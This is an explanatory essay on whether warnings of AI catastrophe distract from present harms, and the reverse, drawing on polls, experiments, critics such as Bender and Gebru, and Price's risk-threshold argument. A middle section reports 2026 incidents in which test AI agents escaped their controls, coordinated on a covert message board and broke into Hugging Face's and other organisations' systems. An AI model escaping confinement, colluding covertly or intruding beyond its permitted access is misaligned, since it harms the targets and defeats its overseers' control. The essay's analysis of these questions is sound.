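# How the public and educators discuss what could go wrong with AI, and whether present harms and long-term dangers compete for attention

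## What people mean by near-term and long-term AI risk

Courts, banks and employers already use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who gets bail, a loan or a job, and several companies are trying to build systems that would outperform people at most mental work. Public debate about the risks of AI therefore ranges from biased credit scores to human extinction. Two recurring questions in this debate are what people think could go wrong with AI and whether attention to one kind of danger reduces attention to another.

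A present harm, or near-term risk, is damage that existing AI systems already cause or could soon cause. For example, many American judges use software that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Crawford and Calo (2016) cite an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that such software wrongly flagged black defendants almost twice as often as white ones.

A long-term risk is damage that depends on more capable systems or builds up over many years. The damage need not be deadly. For example, *Astra* (2026), an Indian classification of AI risks, mentions that people's memory, problem-solving and critical reasoning could decline over decades as they hand more of their thinking to machines. It leaves this danger out of the classification because there is no evidence of it yet in India's public digital services.

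Existential risk is narrower. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) follows the philosopher Toby Ord in defining it as the possibility of human extinction or of an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. The second half of the definition includes futures in which everyone survives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a stable totalitarian regime, built on AI, that nobody can ever remove. It also distinguishes existential risks from catastrophic ones, which threaten huge numbers of people but leave room for recovery.

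Most writers picture an existential catastrophe as a single decisive event caused by a very advanced AI system. Kasirzadeh describes a second path, in which misinformation, surveillance, job displacement and similar problems each weaken institutions a little, until an otherwise manageable shock causes an irreversible collapse. She offers this as a hypothesis and doesn't estimate its probability. If she is right, some present harms are also early stages of an existential risk, and classifying every danger as either near-term or long-term would misclassify them.

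### When a harm arrives and how long it lasts

"Long-term" can refer to when a harm occurs or how long its consequences last. *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) found that academic writers mix these two meanings, along with other contrasts that the paper sorts into four dimensions. One definition it examines uses timing to define near-term issues, as those society is grappling with today, but uses AI's capabilities to define long-term issues, as those that arise only, or much more, once AI is far more advanced.

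Some problems don't fit neatly into either category because the harm begins now and lasts for decades. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices that come from current algorithms could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. For example, if the reoffending score leads a judge to wrongly keep a defendant in jail today, the defendant may lose a job, and the household may still be poorer when the children have grown up. Conversely, a future system could fail and cut power to a region for a day, a harm that would arrive late but have few lasting effects.

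The ambiguity makes surveys harder to interpret. A respondent who selects "job loss" may be thinking of next year's wages or of a permanent change in what human work is worth. A researcher who classifies job loss as a present harm will count both concerns as present harms.

Some damage has no clear date because it builds up gradually. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe a hypothetical person who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the person accepts and keep supplying them, until the person finds it hard to consider others. Li and colleagues argue that an inspector who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong, but they add that repeated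 use can also help people.

### Two claims about attention

The distraction hypothesis holds that talk of existential risk lowers attention to present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) named the hypothesis and tested one version of it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) states it bluntly, sorting risks into an "observable" level, which includes job loss, bias and concentrated power, and a "speculative" level that it says diverts attention from the first.

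Reverse crowding-out is the claim that attention to present harms reduces attention to long-term consequences. The philosopher Huw Price comes close to making this claim in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), where he complains that critics, including the editors of *Nature*, want to push existential risk aside in favour of conversations about immediate risks. He documents what the critics urged but does not measure whether anyone's attention shifted as a result.

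Claims about attention are easy to confuse with judgements about priorities. *Why They Disagree* (2025) collects arguments from people who debate AI risk. One is that a theatrical focus on extinction crowds out more concrete harms. Another is that the danger is distant and so should not dominate current priorities. Evidence about attention could refute the first argument but could not settle the second, which depends on how people ought to weigh a distant danger against a near one.

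People's worries, newspaper coverage and government budgets work differently, so each claim can also be true of one and false of another. That makes six claims to test.

| Where attention goes | Distraction hypothesis | Reverse crowding-out |
|---|---|---|
| A person's worries | People who hear about extinction worry less about bias or job loss | People who hear about bias or job loss worry less about long-term consequences |
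| News coverage | Stories about catastrophe take space from stories about present harms | Stories about present harms take space from stories about long-term consequences |
| Laws and budgets | Lawmakers and funders who act on catastrophic risk do less about present harms | Lawmakers and funders who act on present harms do less about long-term consequences |

People can start worrying about one thing without worrying less about another. But money granted to one project can't also fund a second, and legislative time is nearly as fixed. News coverage falls somewhere in between, since editors can run more stories about AI in total. Suppose a paper prints 20 stories on AI risk in one year, 10 of them about bias, and 60 the next year, 15 of them about bias. The share about bias has fallen from a half to a quarter, but readers get more stories about it. Whether that counts as crowding out depends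 on whether one cares about the share or the number, and on what the paper would have printed otherwise.

Li and colleagues make a distinction that the table does not capture. They argue that vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents both draw attention away from slow, accumulating damage, which has no event to report, no clear culprit and no easy measure. For example, an imagined pandemic and a leaked file would both distract from the gradual loss of independent judgement. They base this argument on the nature of the harms and do not count headlines or research hours, so their claim about attention remains a conjecture.

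### From the blind spot to the 2026 incidents

The complaint that fears about future AI distract from present harms predates the chatbots that made it famous. In October 2016, after the White House published a report on the future of AI, Crawford and Calo argued that such fears were drawing researchers' attention away from systems already used in hospitals and courtrooms. They said there was no agreed method to assess the lasting effects of those systems. They pointed to the "heat maps" that Chicago used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study had found that the maps made certain people more likely to become police targets and did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo wanted funders to pay for much more research of this kind, so their version of the complaint is mainly about research budgets. They gave good examples of neglected harms but did not measure how researchers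 were spending their time.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. The open letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. In a single paragraph, its signatories asked whether machines should flood information channels with propaganda, whether they should automate away all the jobs, and whether society should risk losing control of its civilisation. Half of the letter's questions concern harms other than existential risk.

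The Statement on AI Risk followed on 30 May 2023. Its single sentence calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories named in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement mentions no present harm, but the press release calls it crucial to address the damage that people around the world already feel. A short preamble, which appears in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), says the statement is brief because people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. This difficulty resembles reverse crowding-out, though it has more to do with reluctance to speak than with competition for space.

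Governments took up the subject in November 2023, when Britain convened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the purpose was to identify next steps for the safe development of "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Representatives of 28 countries and the European Union, including China and the United States, agreed a text that covers both kinds of danger. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists bias and privacy among issues of critical importance and refers to frontier models' potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories affirmed the urgency of all these issues but put slightly more emphasis on the frontier risks, which they called "especially urgent" to understand and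 address.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. An agent is a program that plans and uses tools to carry out a task in many steps. These agents were taking part in internal cybersecurity evaluations, behind controls that should have kept them off the internet. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that they got past the controls, then used exposed credentials and security weaknesses to run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI said the breach did not affect customer data or services. The non-profits METR and Redwood Research later examined some of OpenAI's records and found that about 1,200 agents had used a covert message board and about 700 had joined the attack, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts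 say*.

Other cases soon became public. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its test runs and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations, as Chan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. Meta disclosed a similar case involving access to external networks.

These incidents don't fit neatly into the old division. By the definitions above, the Hugging Face breach was a present harm, because existing systems harmed a specific company on known dates. Yet it happened in the way people worried about long-term risk had been predicting, with agents escaping their confinement and working together towards something their operators never asked for. The two-level ranking in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, written only months earlier, has no obvious place for it.

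Some observers changed their minds. The economist Joshua Gans had thought of runaway AI as a set of "scenarios" and had argued for waiting until evidence of danger appeared. After reading the METR and Redwood analysis, Gans concluded in *It's worse* (2026) that the evidence had appeared. The computer scientist Stuart Russell went further, saying in Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* that significant loss-of-control events are already happening. In September a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a practical threshold, the point at which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The July breach looks like at least a partial case, because the agents escaped their constraints and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended.

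Others see a familiar kind of corporate failure. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI, argued in comments carried by The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach 'deeply concerning'* that a system's deceptive behaviour is evidence about its developer's testing and safeguards, not evidence of a will in the software. In *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, the journalist Eoin Higgins (2026) holds that OpenAI had failed to restrict its agents properly and that panicked commentators uncritically accepted an industry story about how powerful the agents were. Dignum and Higgins may well be right about who was to blame, but the agents' behaviour was real even if the company was negligent.

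The incidents don't establish how far things could go. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. A breach of one company's servers does not establish that forecast. People can also see a long-term danger in a present failure. When computer failures hit American airlines, banks and government agencies in November, a cabinet secretary passed on a contact's suspicion that superintelligence was responsible. Investigators pointed to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity, and IBTimes UK found no official or company that had reported evidence of malicious AI.

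In a survey fielded in the first half of 2024, Hoes and Gilardi found that ratings of existential and immediate risks formed two statistically distinct groups. The groups may not separate as cleanly now that "AI acting outside human control" describes events in the news as well as forecasts.

### What the different kinds of study can show

Four kinds of study supply most of the evidence on these questions. A poll can show what people say they fear at one moment, in response to one wording. For CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), YouGov interviewed 2,051 American adults over three days in September. Most worried about AI acting on its own, and even more worried about people misusing it. In a survey experiment, researchers give different material to randomly chosen groups to test whether a message changes their answers, as Hoes and Gilardi did with news headlines and 10,800 participants.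 In a content analysis, researchers code texts systematically, which can show how much space each subject gets in the news but not what readers made of it. In a Delphi study, researchers survey experts over several rounds and let them revise their answers after seeing the group's. This can show where informed opinion converges and how much it still varies. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) rated AI risks for both severity and the likelihood of catastrophic harm.

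## The case that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

In June 2023, soon after hundreds of researchers and executives signed the Statement on AI Risk, the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price and Connelly (2023) quote and criticise that line in *Nature and the Machines*. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) summarise the editors' two main reasons in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. First, the editors thought doomsday talk encouraged countries to race to build AI, and that this race brings companies investment, weakens calls for regulation and makes a catastrophic war with AI weapons more likely. Second, they thought doomsday talk let a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

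Critics who share the editors' view often make four claims at once. They say that attention and money are limited, and that extinction scenarios are too speculative to plan for. They also say that warnings about extinction help AI companies advertise their products and avoid regulation, and that these warnings make the people who build AI look like the main experts on its dangers, at the expense of people it has already harmed. Each claim needs different evidence and could be true even if the others are false.

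### Limited attention and money

Governments can pass only so many laws in a year, and researchers can't study every danger at once. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay for the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues conclude that making extinction a "global priority" must lower the priority of something else. The law professor Ryan Calo, who had complained with Crawford in 2016 that research on existing systems was neglected, makes the same point in an essay that The Wire Science republished. He writes that people can in theory attend to both present and speculative dangers, but that in practice concentrating on the speculative ones has a downside.

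Richards and colleagues add that people take cues from one another about what to worry about, so a frightening idea can take over public conversation. Limits on the open release of AI models, which might prevent a dangerous system from spreading, could also hinder efforts to make AI transparent or prevent monopolies. The essay argues that putting extinction first may weaken work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". For example, teaching people to recognise manipulation by today's AI systems would also help protect them against a more capable one.

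Because attention is limited, talk of extinction must displace some other subject, but not necessarily present AI harms. An editor who runs a story about extinction may drop one about facial recognition or one about a film festival. Richards and colleagues themselves list climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and migration among the subjects that could lose attention. Their argument succeeds only if talk of extinction takes more attention away from present AI harms than it brings to them, and they concede that such talk draws policymakers and the public to AI safety.

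The same problem arises with funding. In September 2025, AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, published *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp. They point out that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. However, research on discrimination lost this money only if the donors would otherwise have spent it there.

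Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, replied to the critics that people can take extinction seriously and still discuss present harms. Swoboda and colleagues go further and suggest that because the danger is so broad, considering it leads people to examine many other risks. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Even so, they admit that some trade-offs are real. Someone worried about discrimination might think it urgent to remove biased material from training data, while someone worried about extinction might see no point in it.

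A more specific version of the complaint concerns what governments discuss. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) describe a "visibility gap" between the real-world consequences of AI and speculative risks. They argue that forums such as the Bletchley summit and the G7's Hiroshima AI Process gave priority to catastrophe and to a narrow, technical idea of safety, despite a large research literature on discrimination, false information, privacy, badly paid labour such as data labelling, and the use of natural resources.

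To draw attention to neglected harms, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues reviewed 167 papers and sorted the dangers into 14 categories, according to whether they affect individuals, society or the living environment. The review gives good evidence that researchers had identified a wide range of harms. But the team did not code the summits' documents in the same way, so it did not measure how many of these harms the summits overlooked. The Bletchley Declaration, at least, covered both present harms and catastrophic risks. A review of academic papers also cannot show that the delegates would have discussed data workers if nobody had mentioned extinction.

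### Scenarios too speculative to plan for

Richards and colleagues argue that extinction by AI, which they do not call impossible, would require developments people would notice. An AI system could survive without humans only if mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories all ran automatically, and it could kill people on a vast scale only if it controlled suitable weapons. Each development is a "checkpoint" at which people could intervene. Until these developments occur, they would treat rogue AI much as governments treat asteroid strikes, as an improbable disaster that deserves some research but should not displace more pressing problems.

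The signatories' behaviour made some critics doubt that the danger was close. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They wrote that if industry leaders really believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, those leaders should close their data centres and hand everything over to governments.

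Loi and colleagues object to the arithmetic behind some of the warnings. An expected-value calculation multiplies how much is at stake by the probability that an action will make a difference. Suppose a trillion people could live in the future. A project that lowers the probability of extinction by one in 10,000 would then be worth 100 million lives, ten times as much as a project that is certain to save ten million people today. If the true reduction is one in ten million, the first project is worth only 100,000 lives and the ranking reverses. Nobody can check which figure is right, because there is no record of past extinctions by AI. Surveys of experts collect personal judgements, and Loi and colleagues think putting those judgements into a formula makes them look far more reliable than they are.

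Loi and colleagues say that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects to a sole focus on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system with general cognitive abilities. Like Kasirzadeh, they describe a gradual route to collapse, in which violations of human rights erode democracy, weakened democracies fail to cooperate, and without cooperation countries can't deal with existential threats. They consider this about as plausible as a disaster caused by an AI system with the wrong goals, but acknowledge that it would take empirical research to show whether long-term thinkers systematically neglect this route.

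Uncertainty about extinction isn't enough reason to set it aside, because people insure their houses without knowing the odds of a fire. Setting it aside is justified only if the scenarios are so improbable or poorly understood that preparing now is a poor use of resources, or if warning signs would appear early enough for people to act on them.

Swoboda and colleagues doubt that the later checkpoints would hold. By definition, a superintelligence would greatly exceed humans at planning and persuasion as well as calculation. It might make money by trading or talk people into giving it what it needed, so its dependence on humans would give them little protection. Swoboda and colleagues think checkpoints before such a system exists would be more useful, and they read the 2023 pause letter as an attempt to use one. If they are right, the checkpoint argument supports acting early on existential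 risk, nearly the opposite of what Richards and colleagues wanted.

Some warnings of catastrophe don't depend on the interests of trillions of future people. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the probability that AI will wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent, according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Anyone who accepts that estimate has reason to act for the sake of people alive today. But the estimate is one person's judgement, so the complaint about false precision applies fully to it.

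### The benefit to AI companies

Calo asks why the people who profit from AI were leading the call to fear it, and he sees two possible reasons. One is that warning about a hypothetical threat costs a company far less than fixing biased products, protecting workers or using less energy. The other is that the warnings advertise the product. If AI might end the world, it must be very powerful, so businesses will worry about being left behind if they don't buy it, and governments will worry about being overtaken by China.

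Alex Hanna and Emily Bender make a harsher case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and management software that cheats workers of wages. They also say company labs publish "junk science" that outsiders can't reproduce. For example, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems that weren't in its training data, but it would not describe the data, so nobody could check. They argue that people who fear extinction then cite such claims, and regulators end up studying imaginary scenarios.

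A company can also make its product sound frightening by leaving out details. Developers publish "system cards", which describe a model's training and failures. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the card for GPT-4 includes a much-repeated story about the model's behaviour but omits the prompts and interventions that humans supplied. Readers might therefore credit the model with more initiative than it had.

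In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026), head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, compares AI companies with cigarette makers, who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. AI executives, he argues, instead draw attention to future dangers so that current ones seem small. He points to the timing of the pause letter, which appeared while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, a law designed around documented harms. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and praised voluntary rules written by American companies. She later pushed to weaken much of the Act.

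However, a warning can be true even if the company giving it has a motive to exaggerate. The argument needs evidence that the warnings raised sales or weakened laws. Kayser-Bril shows that one event followed another, but he offers no direct evidence that fear of extinction changed von der Leyen's mind about the Act. Ordinary lobbying could have produced the same result. Investment is also hard to attribute to the warnings. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the alarm.

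They also find the supposed strategy odd, because frightened politicians are more likely to regulate. California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it partly because he feared it would burden the state's AI companies. In that case, at least, the companies' interests were a reason not to act on catastrophic risk.

Some company executives also take the other side of the debate. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the *Noema* essay, is a vice president at Google. If a financial interest were enough to discredit the warnings, it would discredit some of the complaints about distraction too.

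### Who counts as an expert

Mhairi Aitken, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, wrote in *New Scientist* in June 2023 that the extinction claims were frightening because they were redirecting conversations about AI, not because they were true. She later worked on the visibility-gap paper, which includes an example of why it matters who describes a risk. Suppose a company discovers that its software for screening job applicants is racially biased. Civil society groups may see a violation of rights, while the company may see a danger to its reputation. If only the company's engineers and managers describe the risk, they could leave out the rejected applicants.

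Philosophers call a deeper form of this problem hermeneutical injustice. The philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term for cases in which society fails to understand an important part of people's experience because those people have too little part in shaping shared ideas. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) apply her idea to AI rules that rich countries write and poorer countries must live under. They argue that even the meaning of a "worst case" depends on who is asked. People in a laboratory may picture a runaway superintelligence, while people elsewhere may picture foreign systems that slowly displace their own ways of thinking.

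News coverage can strengthen the same hierarchy. Hinton told the BBC programme *Newsnight* in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", and Prospect reports that the presenter could only respond with astonishment. Bender complained that journalists treat industry insiders as authorities whether they promise wonders or predict disaster, and either ignore critics or label them sceptics.

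Talk of extinction is a distraction in this sense only if the talk itself raises the AI builders' standing or keeps other people out of the debate. Swoboda and colleagues answer that rich companies dominate policy debates in many industries, including ones where they play dangers down. Gwagwa and Mollema's explanation also suggests a different cause, because unequal power between countries would exclude people from a debate about bias too. If everyone stopped discussing superintelligence, a man arrested because of a faulty face match would not automatically gain a say in the debate.

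Still, this claim probably holds up best of the four, because it doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely. An engineer can be right about how a model might escape its controls and know little about what it does when a benefits office uses it. Loi and colleagues suggest a practical remedy, which is to assess how AI systems affect fundamental rights using evidence from a wide range of people. These assessments wouldn't require anyone to stop studying catastrophic risks.

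### After the breaches and the calls to slow down

Most of these arguments developed when loss of control was only a forecast. In 2026, AI agents broke into real organisations. In late July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta asked the American government for tools to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). In September, Amodei called on companies to "pace the frontier", and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea.

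The leading critics did not change their minds. Bender had told the BBC in the spring that companies were saying "look over here" to hide environmental destruction and exploited labour, according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). After the breaches, she and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru wrote an article for *MIT Technology Review*, published in Turkish as *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*. Like Dignum and Higgins, they blame OpenAI's negligence for the breach, citing cybersecurity specialists. They add that claims about an emerging superintelligence are not based on sound science or engineering.

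They may be right about the negligence, but the agents escaped their controls either way, so the argument that this danger is speculative still fails. The outside review of some of OpenAI's records also partly addresses Hanna and Bender's complaint about secrecy. Extinction remains speculative, because the fully automated economy that Richards and colleagues describe does not exist, and the breach is little evidence of how soon it might. The evidence on their checkpoints is mixed, because people noticed the intrusion, but too late to stop it.

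In 2023 critics said that warnings of catastrophe helped AI companies avoid rules. The companies have since asked for rules, and critics now describe other ways they could benefit. Maya Mikhailov, who runs an AI company, told PYMNTS's *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that most business customers don't use the newest models, which cost billions to train. She argued that a pause would let the laboratories save money and sell what they already have, and that new regulation could hurt their cheaper open and Chinese rivals. In an interview with Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru called the companies' requests for rules "a ploy for regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to restrain. She would instead hold the companies liable under existing laws.

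This suspicion has some support. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that the chief executives endorsed a slower pace without naming a model that would arrive later, and Vice President Vance said that their requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse". But Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted in August, Amodei, who has an obvious interest in the matter, rejected the criticism of Anthropic's messaging and marketing and wrote that the fairer complaint was that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised.

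Jacob Coxon's warning is harder to explain as marketing, because he gave up money to make it. Kim reports in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Coxon resigned from Anthropic before his stock options vested and accused both it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. He could still be badly wrong about the danger.

Politicians have also used the warnings in ways the companies probably wouldn't choose. After Meta's chief AI officer said in November that people could lose control of superintelligence, Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. Such calls may not become law, and companies may still shape whatever Congress passes. But the claim that talk of extinction generally weakens calls for regulation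 now looks doubtful. The companies' interests are still a good reason to check who writes the rules, but they don't justify dismissing the danger.

Gebru continues to connect the two subjects. In November, in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she discussed the environmental damage from data centres with the journalist Gil Duran (2026), who asked whether the apocalyptic story was a marketing scheme to seize natural resources. The writer Jasmine Sun saw a different relationship, in which a present harm and a long-term danger gained attention together. On ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, she recalled that in mid-August many Americans were already furious about data centres and the Hugging Face breach was not yet a huge story. As more details emerged, she said, that anger merged with fear of uncontrolled agents, and people on the left who had dismissed AI safety as company marketing began to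 take it seriously. Her account is an impression of a few weeks in American politics.

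## The case that present harms crowd out longer-term dangers

Huw Price answered the *Nature* editors with a rule from risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price thinks people forget the rule because it has no slogan like "correlation is not causation", so he suggested "big bang, low bar". Price and Connelly disclose that he used to be academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he has some stake in the subject.

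His rule concerns what people ought to pay attention to. Anyone who claims that present harms actually draw attention away from longer-term dangers also has to explain why worry about biased software or lost jobs would lead people to break that rule. Several writers have proposed explanations, but the evidence for them is uneven.

### Unequal costs of error

When a man arrives at an emergency room with chest pain, the doctors could send him home while he is having a heart attack, which is a false negative, or keep him for tests when he only has indigestion, which is a false positive. Because the false negative may kill him and the false positive only wastes an afternoon, emergency rooms test many people whose hearts are fine. Criminal courts most want to avoid a false positive, convicting an innocent person, so the prosecution has to prove its case, and some guilty people go free. Price takes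 both examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists, like everyone else, should consider the consequences of being wrong.

Price concludes that anyone who wants to dismiss the danger of human extinction from AI needs a much stronger case than someone who wants to study it, because everyone may die if the danger is wrongly dismissed, whereas preparing for an extinction that was never going to happen wastes only some money and research time. He doesn't claim that AI will cause a catastrophe, but he says that major figures in the field disagree and that the editors of *Nature* could not have had the expertise to settle the matter.

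The argument works best when precautions require little sacrifice. The money spent on a research programme is small compared with eight billion lives, but a worldwide ban on advanced AI could deprive people of medicines they would otherwise have had. An unnecessary ban is also a false positive, and a far more harmful one than an unnecessary study. Supporters should therefore need more evidence for precautions that require greater sacrifice.

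### How low the bar should be

Price's main example is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold weather had caused elastic seals called O-rings to fail in its booster rockets. Six months earlier, engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had warned managers of a catastrophe. The day before the launch, they argued for hours that it was too cold to fly. Thiokol's managers agreed at first, then overruled them under pressure from NASA.

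NASA's managers said they aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per Shuttle launch. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about one in 100. If a Shuttle launched every day, NASA would lose one about every 274 years by the managers' figure and about every 100 days by the engineers'.

Price suggests commercial aviation as a safer comparison for AI. About 100,000 commercial flights take off each day, or 36.5 million a year. If three flights a year have serious accidents, the rate is about one in 12 million, which Price rounds to one in 10 million. He calls this a very crude upper bound on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species.

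The one-in-10-million figure is a loose analogy and may be too lenient. Airlines operate at that rate and still have three serious accidents a year, but none of those accidents threatens humanity's survival. A one-in-10-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, while NASA's target, for a crew of seven, amounts to 0.00007. To match NASA's target on this measure, the chance of extinction would have to be about one in 114 trillion. Price also doesn't specify whether his bar applies to each new AI system, to each year or to the technology as a whole.

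But some researchers' estimates are so high that the exact limit hardly matters. Hubinger's estimate of 10 per cent is a million times higher than one in 10 million. Even a sceptic who is 99 per cent sure that AI can't cause extinction may put the risk above Price's limit. If the chance of extinction is one in 1,000 should the sceptic be wrong, the overall chance is one in 100,000, which is still 100 times too high.

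### Objections to the principle

Nobody can count extinctions caused by AI the way airlines count accidents. Price replies that this is a difference of degree. He points out that the *Challenger* engineers had no large statistical trials either, and that people who manage risks routinely turn experts' judgements into rough probabilities because doing nothing is also a choice. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands exact odds before acting, but a weaker one to Loi and colleagues' complaint about false precision. The *Challenger* engineers who predicted the O-ring failure had designed the system, and Price admits that AI researchers have a much less direct link to a technology that does not exist yet.

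Another worry is that tiny chances of vast losses could dominate every decision. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after a story in which an unarmed mugger promises a man an astronomical reward tomorrow if he hands over his wallet today. However little the man trusts him, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make paying look like a good bet. In the same way, someone could block any new technology by claiming it might destroy the world.

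Price finds this objection reasonable and would rely on experts to filter out silly claims. He adds that the objection isn't relevant to AI at present, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". That reply depends on how accurate those probabilities are. If the true chance is more than a million times lower than Hubinger's estimate, it falls below Price's own threshold.

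The principle also leaves open how much attention a danger deserves. Under it, a one-in-100 chance of extinction and a one-in-100,000 chance both deserve some, but a government would hardly want to spend the same amount on each. Richards and colleagues could accept Price's principle without changing their minds, since they already think rogue AI merits some research. His argument works against people who want to stop discussing existential risk, as the *Nature* headline urged, but not against people who would give it a small share of the budget. Price acknowledges that finite time and money force choices, and he wants the same community to work on both kinds of risk.

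### Why people might neglect the larger danger

*The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, from CSER, the Cambridge centre where Price worked, summarises a lecture by the law professor Jonathan Wiener. He argued that the public tends to worry more than experts about dangers it has experienced, but less about rare catastrophes. One explanation he gave is the "unavailability heuristic": people judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so a disaster that has never happened seems remote. Another is "mass numbing", in which people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. Wiener also warned that careless precautions could misplace priorities or create a new catastrophic risk while reducing an old one.

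Elections provide the best evidence that governments neglect prevention. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American disaster spending with election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief after a disaster but not for preparing for one, although the study estimates that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage. The federal government spent about thirty times as much on relief as on preparedness between 1985 and 2010, according to Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*

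Voters may be less short-sighted than these figures suggest. Bechtel and Mannino asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief, and to say how they would vote on a hypothetical flood dam. Patient people were keener on preparedness than others, but people who had lived through disasters were not. In experiments, telling people that prevention was effective or cheap also raised support for it. In *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, the 2035 Initiative draws on research by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor to argue that legislators underestimate how much voters value preparation. So politicians may neglect prevention partly because they misjudge the public.

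All these studies compare two ways of dealing with the same kinds of disaster. They don't show that a senator who acts on deepfakes will do less about loss of control.

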